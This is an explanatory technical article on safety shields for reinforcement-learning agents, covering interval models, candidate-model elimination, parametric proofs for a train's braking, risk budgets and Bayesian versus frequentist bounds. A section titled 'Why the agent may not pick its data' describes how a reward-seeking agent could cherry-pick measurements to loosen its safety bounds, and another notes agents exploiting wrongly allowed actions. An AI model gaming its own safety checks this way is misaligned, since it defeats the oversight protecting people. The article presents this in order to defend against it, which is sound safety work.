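A belief support can handle vague observations but not false ones. If a neural network reports "corridor" when the robot is at the ledge, the update discards the true state and the guarantee no longer holds. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the single reading with a set of plausible states and blocks any action that would be unsafe in any of them, though it leaves a guarantee for individual decisions to future work. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) estimates from samples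 how often the network reports each state when the agent is in another, and puts an interval around each rate. Its main test is an aircraft taxiing task in which a network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline.

### A graph without probabilities

Brorholt and colleagues start with the full transition graph and no data. If an action has only one possible outcome, that outcome has probability 1. For every other action, each outcome could have almost any probability, and one of their estimators sets the lower limit at 0.00000001.

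With intervals this wide, the worst case puts nearly all the probability on the worst outcome. An action's worst-case safety is then 1 if the agent can certainly stay safe for the next h steps, and close to 0 otherwise. So before any data arrive, the threshold allows and blocks the same actions as Alshiekh and colleagues' game would over h steps.

The resemblance ends when no action passes. Brorholt and colleagues' fallback rule then allows every action whose worst-case value is within 0.01 of the safest action's. If all the worst-case values are close to 0, every action falls within that margin, so the most pessimistic shield possible blocks nothing. In practice, their robust shields relied mostly on this rule until the first update, after 1,000 episodes.

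*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* applies the same limit in every state and has no fallback. This gives a guarantee for the whole run when the agent's perception is perfect, but the agent may get stuck in a state with no allowed action. Before the first episode, a designer should list the reachable states where this can happen and choose a backup policy for each.

An extra outcome in the graph makes the first shield stricter, and data can later show that the outcome is rare. A missing outcome has probability zero in the model, so more data on the other outcomes will not correct the omission.

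### A dataset from earlier runs

To build their shield from a fixed dataset, Galesloot and colleagues count how often each action of the existing (baseline) policy led to each next state. They turn the counts into an interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability. They then calculate each action's worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, and block the action if this probability is not above 1 − θ. With δ = 0.1, the intervals contain the true transition probabilities with at least 90% confidence. If they do, every allowed action's true probability of reaching a target safely is also above 1 − θ.

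The agent then learns from the records alone. Galesloot and colleagues build on an existing method that departs from the baseline policy only where the data contain enough examples of an action, and copies the baseline everywhere else. That method assumes the baseline is safe. The shield removes the need for this assumption by redistributing the baseline's probability for blocked actions equally among the allowed ones.

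Each experiment ran 1,000 times on four tasks. Three tasks had 26 to 64 states and used θ = 0.2, and the fourth, a simplified Pacman game, had 117,649 states and used θ = 0.01. Shielding helped most when data were scarce. In Pacman, the average of the ten worst shielded runs beat the average of all the unshielded runs at every dataset size. On a frozen lake full of holes, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

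These results are weaker evidence of safety than of performance. Galesloot and colleagues judge safety by whether the average reward is negative, but a policy that occasionally falls into a hole could still have a nonnegative average. The guarantee also assumes that some action passes in every state, which is hard to believe for Pacman. An action that might lead straight into a ghost can pass only once its margin of error is below 0.01. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 15,000 observations of the same action in the same state, even if the designer assigns all of δ to that one transition. The Pacman shield probably depended heavily on its fallback rule, which allows the actions closest to the limit when no action meets it.

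More data can even make the shielded baseline worse, because as the intervals narrow, more actions pass a fixed θ, including some that lower the baseline's performance. Galesloot and colleagues chose their thresholds to suit small datasets and kept them for large ones.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield has no fallback, and they could not construct it for one version of Pacman when they had too few samples. The shield also limits the risk of the whole run by tracking how much of the permitted failure probability remains. In the earlier chain of four gambles, the first gamble would use up the entire allowance, so the shield would block the other three. The robust shields met their safety limits in the experiments, although each evaluation covered only 15 episodes.

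One method infers an unknown transition graph by assuming that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. It adds up the lower bounds on the probabilities of the outcomes seen so far. Once the sum exceeds 1 minus the minimum, the remaining probability is too small for there to be an unseen outcome.

More data cannot correct a wrong safety label. If the designer has marked a pit as safe, recording a thousand falls makes the estimated probability of falling more precise, but the shield still treats the fall as safe. Modelling an exit from a dead end that does not exist is also dangerous here, because the requirement includes reaching a target. The interval model gives the exit a tiny positive probability, so with no time limit the agent seems certain to escape eventually.

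### A family of candidate models

Sometimes a designer can narrow the environment down to a few possibilities. A pedestrian may carry on along the pavement or step into the road. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give each possibility its own model, with equations for the motion, a controller, and a formal proof that the controller is safe if the equations are right. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

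1. Remove every model that cannot explain the last observed movement.
2. Find the actions that are safe under all the remaining models.
3. Let the learner choose one of them.

If the initial set contains the true model, the agent never acts unsafely, because no observation can rule that model out and the agent takes only actions that are safe under it. Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simulated cruise control with an unknown error in the car's acceleration. The car never crashed in 1,000 episodes, compared with 204 crashes under an earlier method. The candidate models included the true error, so the experiment confirms the safety guarantee but doesn't test the assumption that the initial set contains the true model.

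An unnecessary candidate model doesn't make the shield less safe, but it may block actions until an observation rules it out. Fulton and Platzer prove that observations eventually rule out the wrong models if, in every state, each wrong model can be exposed by an action that is safe under all the models. No such action exists in the earlier example, where the ledge is solid in one world and weak in the other.

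If the true model is not among the candidates, the agent may act unsafely at any time. The observations may also eliminate every candidate, and the algorithm then allows all actions because no model is left to rule any out. As with the water tank, the agent needs a backup policy at that point.

Elimination works less well when outcomes are random. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) considers a finite set of MDPs with the same states but different transitions, and looks for one policy certain to reach a target in all of them. Its method tracks the current state and the environments that are still possible. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) extends the idea to hidden states and removes an environment when the observations are incompatible with it. A single fall from the ledge rules out a slip rate of zero, but no number of clean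 crossings rules out a slip rate of 0.3, because a clean crossing is always possible at that rate. Rejecting that rate from clean crossings requires statistical error bounds.

With candidate models, however, the robot can use what it learns in safe places to assess dangerous ones. Suppose the ledge and the long path are cut from the same rock, which is either sound granite or crumbling shale. The robot can examine the rock on the long path and rule out shale before it steps on the ledge. With an interval model that treats each action separately, what the robot learns on the path can't inform its estimate of the ledge.

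### The first shield at the ledge

The table shows what the first robust shield does at the ledge, where the true slip rate is 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.05. The rows with logs use Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.1.

| What the designer has | Highest slip rate considered | First shield |
|---|---|---|
| Map that lists a fall as possible | 1 | Ledge closed, long path open |
| Coarser map that merges the ledge with the long path | 1 | Both closed |
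| Sensor that cannot tell the ledge from the long path | 1 | Both closed until the robot has located itself |
| Graph that omits the fall | 0 | Ledge open, however slippery it is |
| Logs of 1,000 crossings with 20 falls | 0.059 | Ledge closed |
| Logs of 2,000 crossings with 40 falls | 0.047 | Ledge open |
| Candidate slip rates of 0.02 and 0.3 | 0.3 | Ledge closed |
| Candidate slip rates of 0.01 and 0.04 | 0.04 | Ledge open |

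A designer with several models has to combine them according to how they relate to the true environment. If a rough map and an interval model both over-approximate it, the shield can allow any action that is safe under either model. The 2,000 logged crossings can then let the shield allow a ledge that it would block using the map alone, with the confidence that the intervals provide. If only one model is correct and the designer doesn't know which, the shield must block every action that is unsafe under any of them.

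## Proving a shield safe before its parameters are known

Fulton and Platzer's cruise control needed a separate model and proof for each possible error in the car's acceleration. That is practical for a handful of candidates, but not for a quantity like the strength of a train's brakes, which can take any value in a range. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have an expert prove one controller safe for every value within certain bounds, which stay in the proof as symbols. As measurements tighten the bounds at run time, the shield allows more actions without anyone redoing the proof or recomputing the shield, whereas a shield from model checking has to be replaced when its model changes.

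### A train with unknown brakes

A train at position x, moving at speed v, must stop before point e, where its permission to use the track ends. At least once every T seconds, the agent chooses a commanded acceleration u between −B (full braking) and A (full power). The actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown to the agent. (Here θ is a property of the train, not the risk tolerance of earlier sections.) For example, worn brakes would lower θ, and a steady downhill slope would make φ positive.

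The shield uses a lower bound θ_min and an upper bound θ_max on θ, and an upper bound φ_max on φ. Full braking is then certain to slow the train at a rate of at least

b = θ_min · B − φ_max,

and a train that slows at rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops.

Before the shield allows a command, it checks that the train could follow the command for T seconds and still stop in time. Let a be the highest acceleration that the command could produce under the bounds. The check, or guard, is

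x + vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b ≤ e.

The first three terms give the position after T seconds, and the last gives the braking distance from the speed reached by then. The table shows the results for a train at 30 m/s with B = 1.2 m/s² and T = 1 second.

| Bounds | Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance | Distance needed to allow u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ from 0.7 to 1.2, φ at most 0.14 | 0.70 | 643 m | 705 m |
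| θ from 0.95 to 1.05, φ at most 0.04 | 1.10 | 409 m | 455 m |
| θ = 1 and φ = 0 known exactly | 1.20 | 375 m | 418 m |

When the train speeds up, the worst case is a = θ_max · u + φ_max. When it brakes, the worst case is a weak response, a = θ_min · u + φ_max. Feng and colleagues' printed guard uses θ_max for every command, which is wrong for partial braking. Suppose the bounds are those in the first row, 650 m remain, and the agent commands u = −0.6. The guard calculates that the train will slow at 0.58 m/s² and need 648 m to stop, so it allows the command. If θ is really 0.7 and φ is 0.14, the train slows at only 0.28 m/s² for that second, and even full braking afterward stops it 11 m too late. This train is an introductory example, and the shields in the experiments use other guards. An attempt to prove the printed guard safe would have failed and exposed the error.

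### What the expert has to prove

The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every control cycle. For the train, it is

b > 0 and x + v²/2b ≤ e,

which means that the train can still stop in time with the braking it is certain to have. The states that satisfy this condition form an invariant set, because full braking keeps the train inside it for ever.

Feng and colleagues write the controller and the train's motion in differential dynamic logic, a language for proving statements about programs that control physical systems. The expert then proves several statements, with the help of KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of a proof:

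- The invariant implies that the train has not passed e.
- If the invariant and the bounds hold before a control cycle, the invariant holds after it, whatever allowed command the agent chooses.
- In every state that satisfies the invariant, the guard allows at least one command.
- Tightening a bound never makes the invariant false.
- Every rule for calculating a bound from measurements is correct.

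The third statement means that the shield always has an allowed action. Running out of allowed actions was a problem for Brorholt and colleagues' robust shields. With the corrected worst case, setting u = −B reduces the guard to the invariant, so full braking always passes the guard and can serve as the backup policy.

The fourth statement prevents new knowledge from turning a safe state into an unsafe one. At 30 m/s with 500 m left, the train is outside the invariant set under the first row's bounds and inside it under the second row's. The opposite change would be dangerous, because the shield might approve a command and then, after a new measurement, have no provably safe command left. This is easy to rule out for the train, because raising θ_min or lowering φ_max can only increase b, and the shield ignores any new bound looser than the current one.

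This one-way rule suits quantities that stay fixed. If the brakes overheat and weaken halfway through a run, a bound that was true becomes false, and the shield cannot loosen it. When conditions vary between episodes, Feng and colleagues reset the bounds at the start of each episode.

The starting bounds must also be correct and tight enough to guarantee some braking. With θ_min = 0.1 and φ_max = 0.14, b is −0.02, and no state satisfies the invariant, not even a standstill. The designer must therefore know in advance that the brakes work, but doesn't need to know how well they work.

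### Spending a safety budget on measurements

In some control cycles, the shield receives a measurement of the train's actual acceleration, with Gaussian noise of known standard deviation σ. To estimate θ, the shield takes two measurements made under different commands and divides the difference in acceleration by the difference in command, which cancels φ. It then calculates a bound on φ from measurements made while the train was coasting or braking.

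No finite set of noisy measurements can make a bound certain, so each calculation has an accepted probability of error, ε. The shield averages the measurements and adds a margin wide enough that the noise exceeds it with probability ε. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.1 m/s², and the shield compares full braking with coasting. Reducing the margin on θ to 0.05 takes about 77 independent pairs of measurements at ε = 10⁻⁴ and about 175 at ε = 10⁻⁸. Making the error probability 10,000 times smaller therefore requires little more than twice the data.

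Each calculation subtracts its ε from a safety budget, which might be 10⁻⁶ for the whole run. If each ε is 10⁻⁸, the budget allows 100 calculations, and the probability that any of them produces a false bound is at most 10⁻⁶. The shield skips any calculation whose ε exceeds the remaining budget. Once the budget is used up, measurements can no longer tighten the bounds, but the guard keeps working with the bounds it has.

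The train can then run indefinitely without adding to the risk, because its safety depends only on whether the bounds are correct. By contrast, under the probabilistic shields described at the start, every risky decision adds to the chance of failure.

A separate inference policy determines when to use the budget, how much to use, and how to weight the measurements. Feng and colleagues either write this policy by hand or learn it together with the policy that drives the train. A bad inference policy wastes the budget and leaves the bounds loose, but it cannot raise the probability of failure above the budget.

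### Why the agent may not pick its data

The error probabilities are correct only if the choice of measurements does not depend on their values. Suppose a bound based on one measurement is wrong 1% of the time. If the agent takes 100 measurements and keeps the one that gives the lowest φ_max, the bound is wrong 63% of the time. An agent seeking reward would benefit from this because a lower φ_max lets it drive faster. Feng and colleagues compare this to *p*-hacking, the practice of searching through data until something looks statistically significant. To prevent it, they let the inference policy see which measurements are available and where the train made them, but hide the values.

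The shield also never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle. The agent can see the current bounds, and its next state depends on them, so the bounds and the next state both carry information about the measurements already used. If reuse were allowed, the agent could learn to reuse a batch only when it had happened to give a favourable bound. Within one cycle, the shield may use the same measurement for several bounds, because the inference policy makes all its choices before any of the measured values can influence it.

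This rule costs data. If the shield uses the 175 pairs in two equal batches, each batch gives a margin of about 0.07, and it cannot combine them later to reach 0.05. The agent must choose between a modest improvement now and a larger one later. (Other statistical methods give intervals that remain valid under repeated looks at the same data.)

### A track of unknown slope

The method can also handle an unknown that varies with position. In Feng and colleagues' second train example, the slope at position x adds an unknown amount f(x) to the train's acceleration. The designer knows only that f never exceeds F and that it changes by at most k per metre.

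A bound on f at the train's current position therefore loosens by k for every metre it travels. The shield uses this to improve its estimate of the stopping distance in three steps. Take a train at 30 m/s with B = 4 m/s², F = 3 m/s² and k = 0.0025:

1. Assuming the worst slope everywhere, the brakes guarantee 1 m/s², and the train stops within 450 m.
2. If f is at most 1 at the current position, it is at most 1 + 0.0025 × 450, or 2.125, anywhere in those 450 m.
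3. The brakes therefore guarantee 1.875 m/s², and the train stops within 240 m.

To bound f at the current position, the shield averages earlier measurements, adding to each a distance penalty of k times its distance from that position. Recent measurements are more relevant, but averaging more measurements reduces the noise. Feng and colleagues tested two extremes. In the first, k was 0.002 and σ was 0.001. At ε = 10⁻⁸, a single measurement then has a noise margin of only 0.006 m/s², while the distance penalty for a measurement made 600 m back is 1.2 m/s². In the second, k was 0.00001 and σ was 1, so the noise margin of a single measurement was 5.6 m/s², more than the steepest slope the designer allowed for.

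In the first setting, using each measurement immediately earned a reward of 9.6, against 8.5 for collecting measurements in batches over 20 steps. In the second, batching earned more, with 8.7 against 6.4. A learned inference policy earned 9.1 in both. Feng and colleagues describe it as matching the best hand-written policy each time, though it did slightly worse in the first setting.

### The guarantee

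Theorem 4.4 of the paper combines the expert's proof with the safety budget. Suppose the expert has proved all the required statements, the environment fits the model, the starting bounds are true, and the starting state satisfies the invariant. With a safety budget of ε, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, however long it lasts and whatever actions the agent proposes.

The argument proceeds one control cycle at a time. In each cycle, the probability that new calculations produce a false bound is at most the error probability allotted to them. If all the bounds are true, the invariant still holds after they are tightened, the guard can allow at least one command, and every command it allows preserves the invariant. The error probabilities over all cycles add up to at most ε.

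An environment fits the model if the train moves as the equations describe and the measurement noise has the stated distribution. The shield also needs the exact position and speed, because the theorem allows noise only in the additional measurements, such as acceleration.

### Trains, a river and an aircraft

Feng and colleagues tested the method in four simulated tasks. In the first, a train carries goods up and down the same hill, and one budget of 10⁻³ covers all of training. The other three tasks change from episode to episode, and each episode has a budget of 10⁻⁷. The comparison agent's shield had inference switched off and kept the original bounds, but its policy still received the tightened bounds as inputs.

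The table gives averages over three training runs. Training lasted 80,000 steps for the fixed hill and 400,000 for the other tasks, and testing lasted 10,000 steps.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, inference off | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a fixed hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Varied tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
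| Varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Avoiding an aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Neither kind of shielded agent crashed in training or testing. Inference recovered about half of the reward lost with the fixed shield on the hill, and nearly all of it in the aircraft task.

On the hill, the gain depended on the statistical inequality used to compute the margins. The noise was uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s², and the main agent used Hoeffding's inequality. With Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the noise, the reward was 5.4, no better than with inference off. For 20 measurements at ε = 10⁻⁶, Chebyshev's gives a margin of about 39 m/s², and Hoeffding's gives about 0.35 m/s².

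In the river task, a robot looks for a bridge at night. It doesn't know where the bridge is, and can measure the bridge's position only with its lamp on and from within 5 m. The trained robot walked to the river, switched on the lamp, followed the bank until it detected the bridge, and then used some of its budget to cross. With inference off, it never crossed. The adaptive shield came to allow the crossing because the robot could gather the data from the bank. The train can likewise learn about its brakes while it has plenty of track left. At the ledge, the robot gets data only by crossing, so if the shield blocks the crossing at the start, this method would keep it blocked.

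In the aircraft task, another plane approaches, and the agent must work out whether it follows the rules of a collision-avoidance system. If it does, a gentler manoeuvre is enough. A radio call and the other plane's flight path both provide evidence, and each wrongly indicates compliance with probability 10⁻⁴. Relying on only one would carry a thousand times the risk budget for the episode, but the chance that both are wrong is 10⁻⁸, which is within the budget. This calculation assumes the two errors are independent. If one fault could cause both, the real risk might be close to 10⁻⁴.

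The absence of crashes is weak evidence for a risk as small as 10⁻⁷. Three training runs of 400,000 steps contain at least 12,000 train episodes, and 12,000 episodes without a crash only show that the failure rate is below about 0.00025, so the evidence for 10⁻⁷ is the theorem. Larger risk budgets are easier to test. With a noisy sensor and a budget of 0.1 per episode, the shielded train crashed 124 times in training, in at most about 3% of episodes. That is within the budget, and it shows that false bounds do cause crashes. With a budget of 10⁻³ per episode the average was 0.3 crashes, and with 10⁻⁵ there were none.

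A smaller budget also reduces the reward, but how much depends on the task. In the aircraft task, the reward fell from 10.1 with a budget of 0.1 to 6.0 with a budget of 10⁻⁹, while on the fixed hill it hardly changed.

### The price of the proof

The shields take little compute to run, because checking a command only means evaluating a formula. In the experiments, shielding never took more than 15% of training time. Most of the work comes earlier, when an expert has to find an invariant, write the model and prove the required statements. KeYmaera X proved 27 of the 32 statements in the case studies automatically or with trivial hints, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove the rest in under an hour.

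Language models have since made these proofs easier to produce. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to propose proofs, run them in KeYmaera X and summarize each failure before trying again. This method proved all five of the paper's difficult case studies, including a train with air brakes, within a limit of eight runs and $24 in model costs. KeYmaera X's own automation had proved none of them, and one had taken a human expert three days. Because KeYmaera X checks the result, a mistake by the language model cannot produce a false proof.

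A proof can be correct but about the wrong model. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, asked language models to turn textbook problems about motion into formal models. The best one, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 14 of 20 problems when given five attempts at each. In one formal model of a problem about average speed, a small slip let every stage of the journey last zero seconds, so any answer counted as correct. The researchers caught this by comparing the formal model with the known solution. A new train has no known solution, so engineers have to compare the formal model's predictions with test runs.

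The noise level needs as much care as the equations. If the true σ is twice the stated value, a margin designed to fail with probability 10⁻⁸ fails about once in 400 calculations. A biased sensor is worse because more data don't correct the error. If it always reads 0.1 m/s² too low, averaging more measurements shrinks the margin around the wrong value until φ_max is almost certainly false. An engineer should therefore calibrate the sensor against a trusted instrument and err on the high side when setting σ. The limit k on how fast the slope changes should come from the track's design or a survey.

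Some of these errors show up while the system is running. ModelPlex, a method in KeYmaera X, generates conditions to check during operation. According to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's page *KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems*, the proved safety results apply to the current run as long as these conditions hold. For example, if the bounds guarantee a deceleration of 1.10 m/s² under full braking and the train slows at only 0.9 m/s², the model or a bound is wrong. The failed check may come too late, however, because earlier control decisions may have assumed the stronger braking.

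Learning the equations from data avoids much of the expert's work but gives a weaker guarantee. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses a learned predictor of the next state. When its shield finds an action that passes the safety check, the next state is safe with probability above 1 − δ. When it finds none, it samples several actions and takes the one with the largest predicted clearance, which may still be unsafe. Feng and colleagues' shield, by contrast, always has a backup action that is proved safe, provided the model is correct.

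If the model's assumptions are false, tightening its parameters cannot fix it. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that detects broken assumptions at run time, rewrites the specification and synthesizes a new shield. A train would have to rely on its brakes until the new shield is ready.

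## Bayesian and frequentist error bounds for the learned model

Feng and colleagues' shields depend on bounds for a few numbers in known equations of motion. A shield for an MDP may depend on thousands of transition probabilities, which the designer often has to estimate from counts alone. Suppose the robot has crossed the ledge N times and slipped k times. As before, the robust shield allows the robot to cross once its upper bound on the true slip rate p is at most 0.05.

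Frequentist statisticians treat p as a fixed, unknown number and ask how often a method would give a false bound if someone repeated the crossings many times. Bayesian statisticians describe their uncertainty about p with a probability distribution, the prior, and update it as data arrive. The two approaches can give almost the same bound from the same counts, but with different guarantees.

### From counts to intervals

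Hoeffding's inequality, which set the margins in earlier examples, gives the interval

k/N ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

This interval misses p with probability at most δ, whatever the value of p, provided the crossings are independent and the designer chose N in advance. Papers on learned models often call it a PAC ("probably approximately correct") interval. The margin has to be wide enough for p = 0.5, where observed frequencies vary most, so it is much wider than necessary for rare events such as slips.

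The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of slips in N crossings. Its upper end is the slip rate at which k or fewer slips would occur with probability δ/2, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would. With no slips, the upper end U satisfies (1 − U)^N = δ/2, so

U = 1 − (δ/2)^(1/N).

The general formula uses the Beta distribution, a two-parameter family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. The upper end is the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, N − k), and the lower end is the δ/2 quantile of Beta(k, N − k + 1). When k = 0 the lower end is 0, and when k = N the upper end is 1.

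Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compare confidence intervals for statistical model checking, which verifies a system from samples of its behaviour. Most tools used Hoeffding's inequality, which needs more samples than either the Clopper–Pearson interval or the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, which starts from a normal approximation. Clopper–Pearson intervals are narrower than Wilson intervals when the probability is near 0 or 1, but wider when it is near 0.5. Since a shield mostly deals with rare failures, Clopper–Pearson is usually the better choice.

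### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian can use a Beta(a, b) prior for p. After k slips in N crossings, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(a + k, b + N − k). The prior therefore works like a record of earlier crossings, with a counting as slips and b as clean crossings. A credible interval is a range that contains p with posterior probability 1 − δ.

When an action has more than two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution plays the same role, with one parameter per outcome. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) give the example of an action whose outcomes have true probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Ten trials produce counts of 3, 2 and 5. With a prior of (1, 1, 1), the posterior parameters are 4, 3 and 6, and the posterior mean probabilities are 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46.

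The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every slip rate as equally likely. After N clean crossings, the upper end of the resulting credible interval is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/(N + 1)). This equals the Clopper–Pearson upper bound for N + 1 clean crossings.

A designer can also use the posterior's most probable value without an interval. One of Brorholt and colleagues' estimators does this with a prior weight of 10 for each outcome. At the ledge, the estimate is (k + 9)/(N + 18), which takes 162 clean crossings to drop to 0.05. The heavy prior makes early estimates cautious, but the estimator has no margin of error. As data accumulate, the estimate approaches the observed frequency, and a ledge whose risk is slightly above the tolerance can easily look acceptable.

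### One ledge among 6,400 transitions

The robust shield combines the intervals of every transition that affects safety, and its guarantee requires all of them to contain the true probabilities. If a model has 6,400 uncertain transitions and each interval has a 0.05 probability of being wrong, 320 intervals will be wrong on average. These errors have a disproportionate effect because a reward-seeking agent tends to use whatever actions the shield wrongly allows as a result.

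The usual remedy is the union bound, which caps the probability of at least one error at the sum of the individual error probabilities. To keep the total at 0.05, the designer gives each transition an error probability of 0.05/6,400, or about 0.0000078. The table shows how many slip-free crossings each method then needs before the shield opens the ledge.

| Method | Error of 0.05 for the ledge alone | Error of 0.05 shared by 6,400 transitions |
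|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 738 | 2,491 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 72 | 243 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 71 | 242 |
| Bayesian, Beta(1, 99) prior | 0 | 144 |

All of these intervals are two-sided. A designer who needs only an upper bound can put the whole error probability on that side. For a 95% bound on the ledge alone, the uniform prior then needs 58 clean crossings and Clopper–Pearson needs 59. Most of the gap between 58 and the 243 in the table comes from the correction for 6,400 transitions, so it does not show that Bayesian statistics are four times as efficient. A Bayesian who wants all the intervals to be right together has to make the same correction.

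The correction adds fairly few crossings, because the required number grows with the logarithm of the number of transitions. With 64,000 transitions, Clopper–Pearson would need 288 clean crossings instead of 243. Slips add many more. The real ledge has a slip rate of 0.02, and if the robot observes exactly that rate, Clopper–Pearson needs about 900 crossings, including 18 falls. Hoeffding needs 6,919 crossings, including about 138 falls.

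Meggendorfer and colleagues suggest ways to divide the error probability among fewer intervals. An action with only two outcomes needs just one interval, because the two probabilities sum to 1. If every action in the model has two outcomes, this halves the number of intervals and reduces 243 crossings to 230. The designer can also skip transitions whose exact probabilities cannot affect the safety requirement. In their experiments, these reductions and the better intervals together cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

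Pooling data can save more samples. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) combines the counts of transitions known to have the same probability. If ten ledges are identical, the robot needs 243 clean crossings in total rather than 243 on each ledge. But the designer has to know that the ledges are identical. If one is icy, the pooled bound can be false for that ledge, no matter how many times the robot crosses the others.

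The Beta(1, 99) prior has a mean slip rate of 0.01 and a 95% upper bound of about 0.03, so a shield that uses this bound for the ledge alone opens it before any trials. If the true slip rate is 0.2, the ledge stays open after the first fall and usually closes at the second, which comes at the tenth crossing on average. At the corrected error level, a shield with the same prior keeps the ledge closed until the robot has made 144 crossings without a slip.

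### Intervals that adapt to conflicting data

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use linearly updating intervals, which give the prior less weight when the data contradict it. Each transition has a prior interval from L to U and two strengths, which represent the smallest and largest number of trials that the prior could be worth. After k occurrences in N trials, the new interval runs from

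(nL + k)/(n + N) to (nU + k)/(n + N).

Here n is the larger strength if the observed frequencies agree with the prior intervals and the smaller one otherwise. The method then adds N to both strengths.

Suppose the prior upper bound on the slip rate is 0.04, with strengths of 50 and 100, and the robot then slips on 20 of 100 crossings. Because this data conflicts with the prior, the update uses the smaller strength, and the upper bound rises to 0.147 instead of the 0.12 that the larger strength would give. Feng and colleagues' bounds, by contrast, can never loosen during a run.

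Capping the strengths reduces the weight of old data in the intervals, which is useful when the environment changes. Suilen and colleagues tested this on a chain of 30 states by swapping the transition probabilities partway through learning. Linearly updating intervals were the only method that found the best policy both before and after the change. They excluded Hoeffding intervals from this test because the guarantee no longer holds once the probabilities have changed.

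Linearly updating intervals have no guarantee for a finite number of samples. With Suilen and colleagues' default settings (a prior interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and strengths of 5 and 10), the ledge opens after 95 clean crossings. Doubling the strengths would raise that to 190. The formula contains no error probability δ that could be divided among 6,400 transitions.

A more basic problem is that a linearly updating interval eventually becomes narrower than the error it should cover. As the number of samples N grows, the interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the random variation in an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. After 10,000 crossings of a ledge with a slip rate of 0.05, the upper bound from a single update is below the true rate about a third of the time. The error is usually less than half a percentage point by then, so the number is a good estimate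 of the slip rate but not a reliable upper bound for the shield.

Suilen and colleagues also offer Hoeffding intervals, but their printed formula divides the margin by the number of transitions, whereas the union bound requires dividing the error probability. In a model with 6,400 transitions, the printed formula would make each margin thousands of times too small.

### What each guarantee covers

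A frequentist guarantee holds for every fixed environment, while a Bayesian guarantee holds on average over the prior. Petrik and Russell explain that frequentists treat the data as random and the true model as fixed, whereas Bayesians treat the observed data as fixed and the true model as random.

Before any data arrive, the Beta(1, 99) prior's upper bound of 0.03 is correct for 95% of ledges drawn from that prior, but it is always too low for a ledge with a slip rate of 0.2. Even the uniform prior can fall slightly short of the frequentist standard, because a ledge with a slip rate of 0.05 produces 58 clean crossings in a row about 5.1% of the time, just over the permitted 5%.

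The frequentist approach works best when a robot faces one unfamiliar ledge and nobody knows what population of ledges it came from. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid credible intervals because they cannot justify a prior for systems in general, though they accept them where the prior is known.

The Bayesian approach works best when the prior summarizes real evidence. Suppose a company has surveyed thousands of similar ledges and found that their slip rates follow Beta(1, 99), so only about 6 in 1,000 exceed the tolerance. Requiring 243 clean crossings in a row on every new ledge would ignore this evidence and cause many falls, since even a ledge with a slip rate of 0.01 rarely gives a clean run that long. The company could reasonably open every ledge from the start, though robots on the few ledges above the tolerance would face a much higher risk than the average slip rate suggests.

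Petrik and Russell also use the posterior to avoid unnecessary caution. A separate interval for each probability protects against every combination of errors, but the shield needs only a lower bound on the action's probability of staying safe. That probability is a weighted average of the safety values of the next states. Their method, designed for rewards, bounds such an average directly. The values and the model depend on each other, so the method alternates between them until the bound holds for the final values.

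A designer who has no prior but can access many environments can sample them. Schnitzer and colleagues simulated a drone in randomly drawn weather conditions and learned an interval model for each of 300 conditions. In the worst of these models, the drone's policy completed its task with a probability of at least 0.71. With 99% confidence, the policy's probability of success falls below 0.71 in at most 2.7% of new conditions, assuming they come from the same distribution as the sample.

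### Looking at the data more than once

The frequentist intervals so far are valid only if the designer checks the data once, after a number of crossings fixed in advance, but an adaptive shield requires repeated checks. Suppose the designer uses a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound and checks the ledge after 59, 93, 124 and 153 crossings. The designer opens the ledge if the robot has not slipped by the first check, or has slipped at most once by the second, twice by the third or three times by the fourth. A ledge with a slip rate just above 0.05 passes any single check about 5% of the time, but its chance of passing at least one is 7.5% after two checks and 10.6% after all four. If the designer recomputes the bound after every crossing indefinitely, the bound is certain to fall below the true slip rate eventually.

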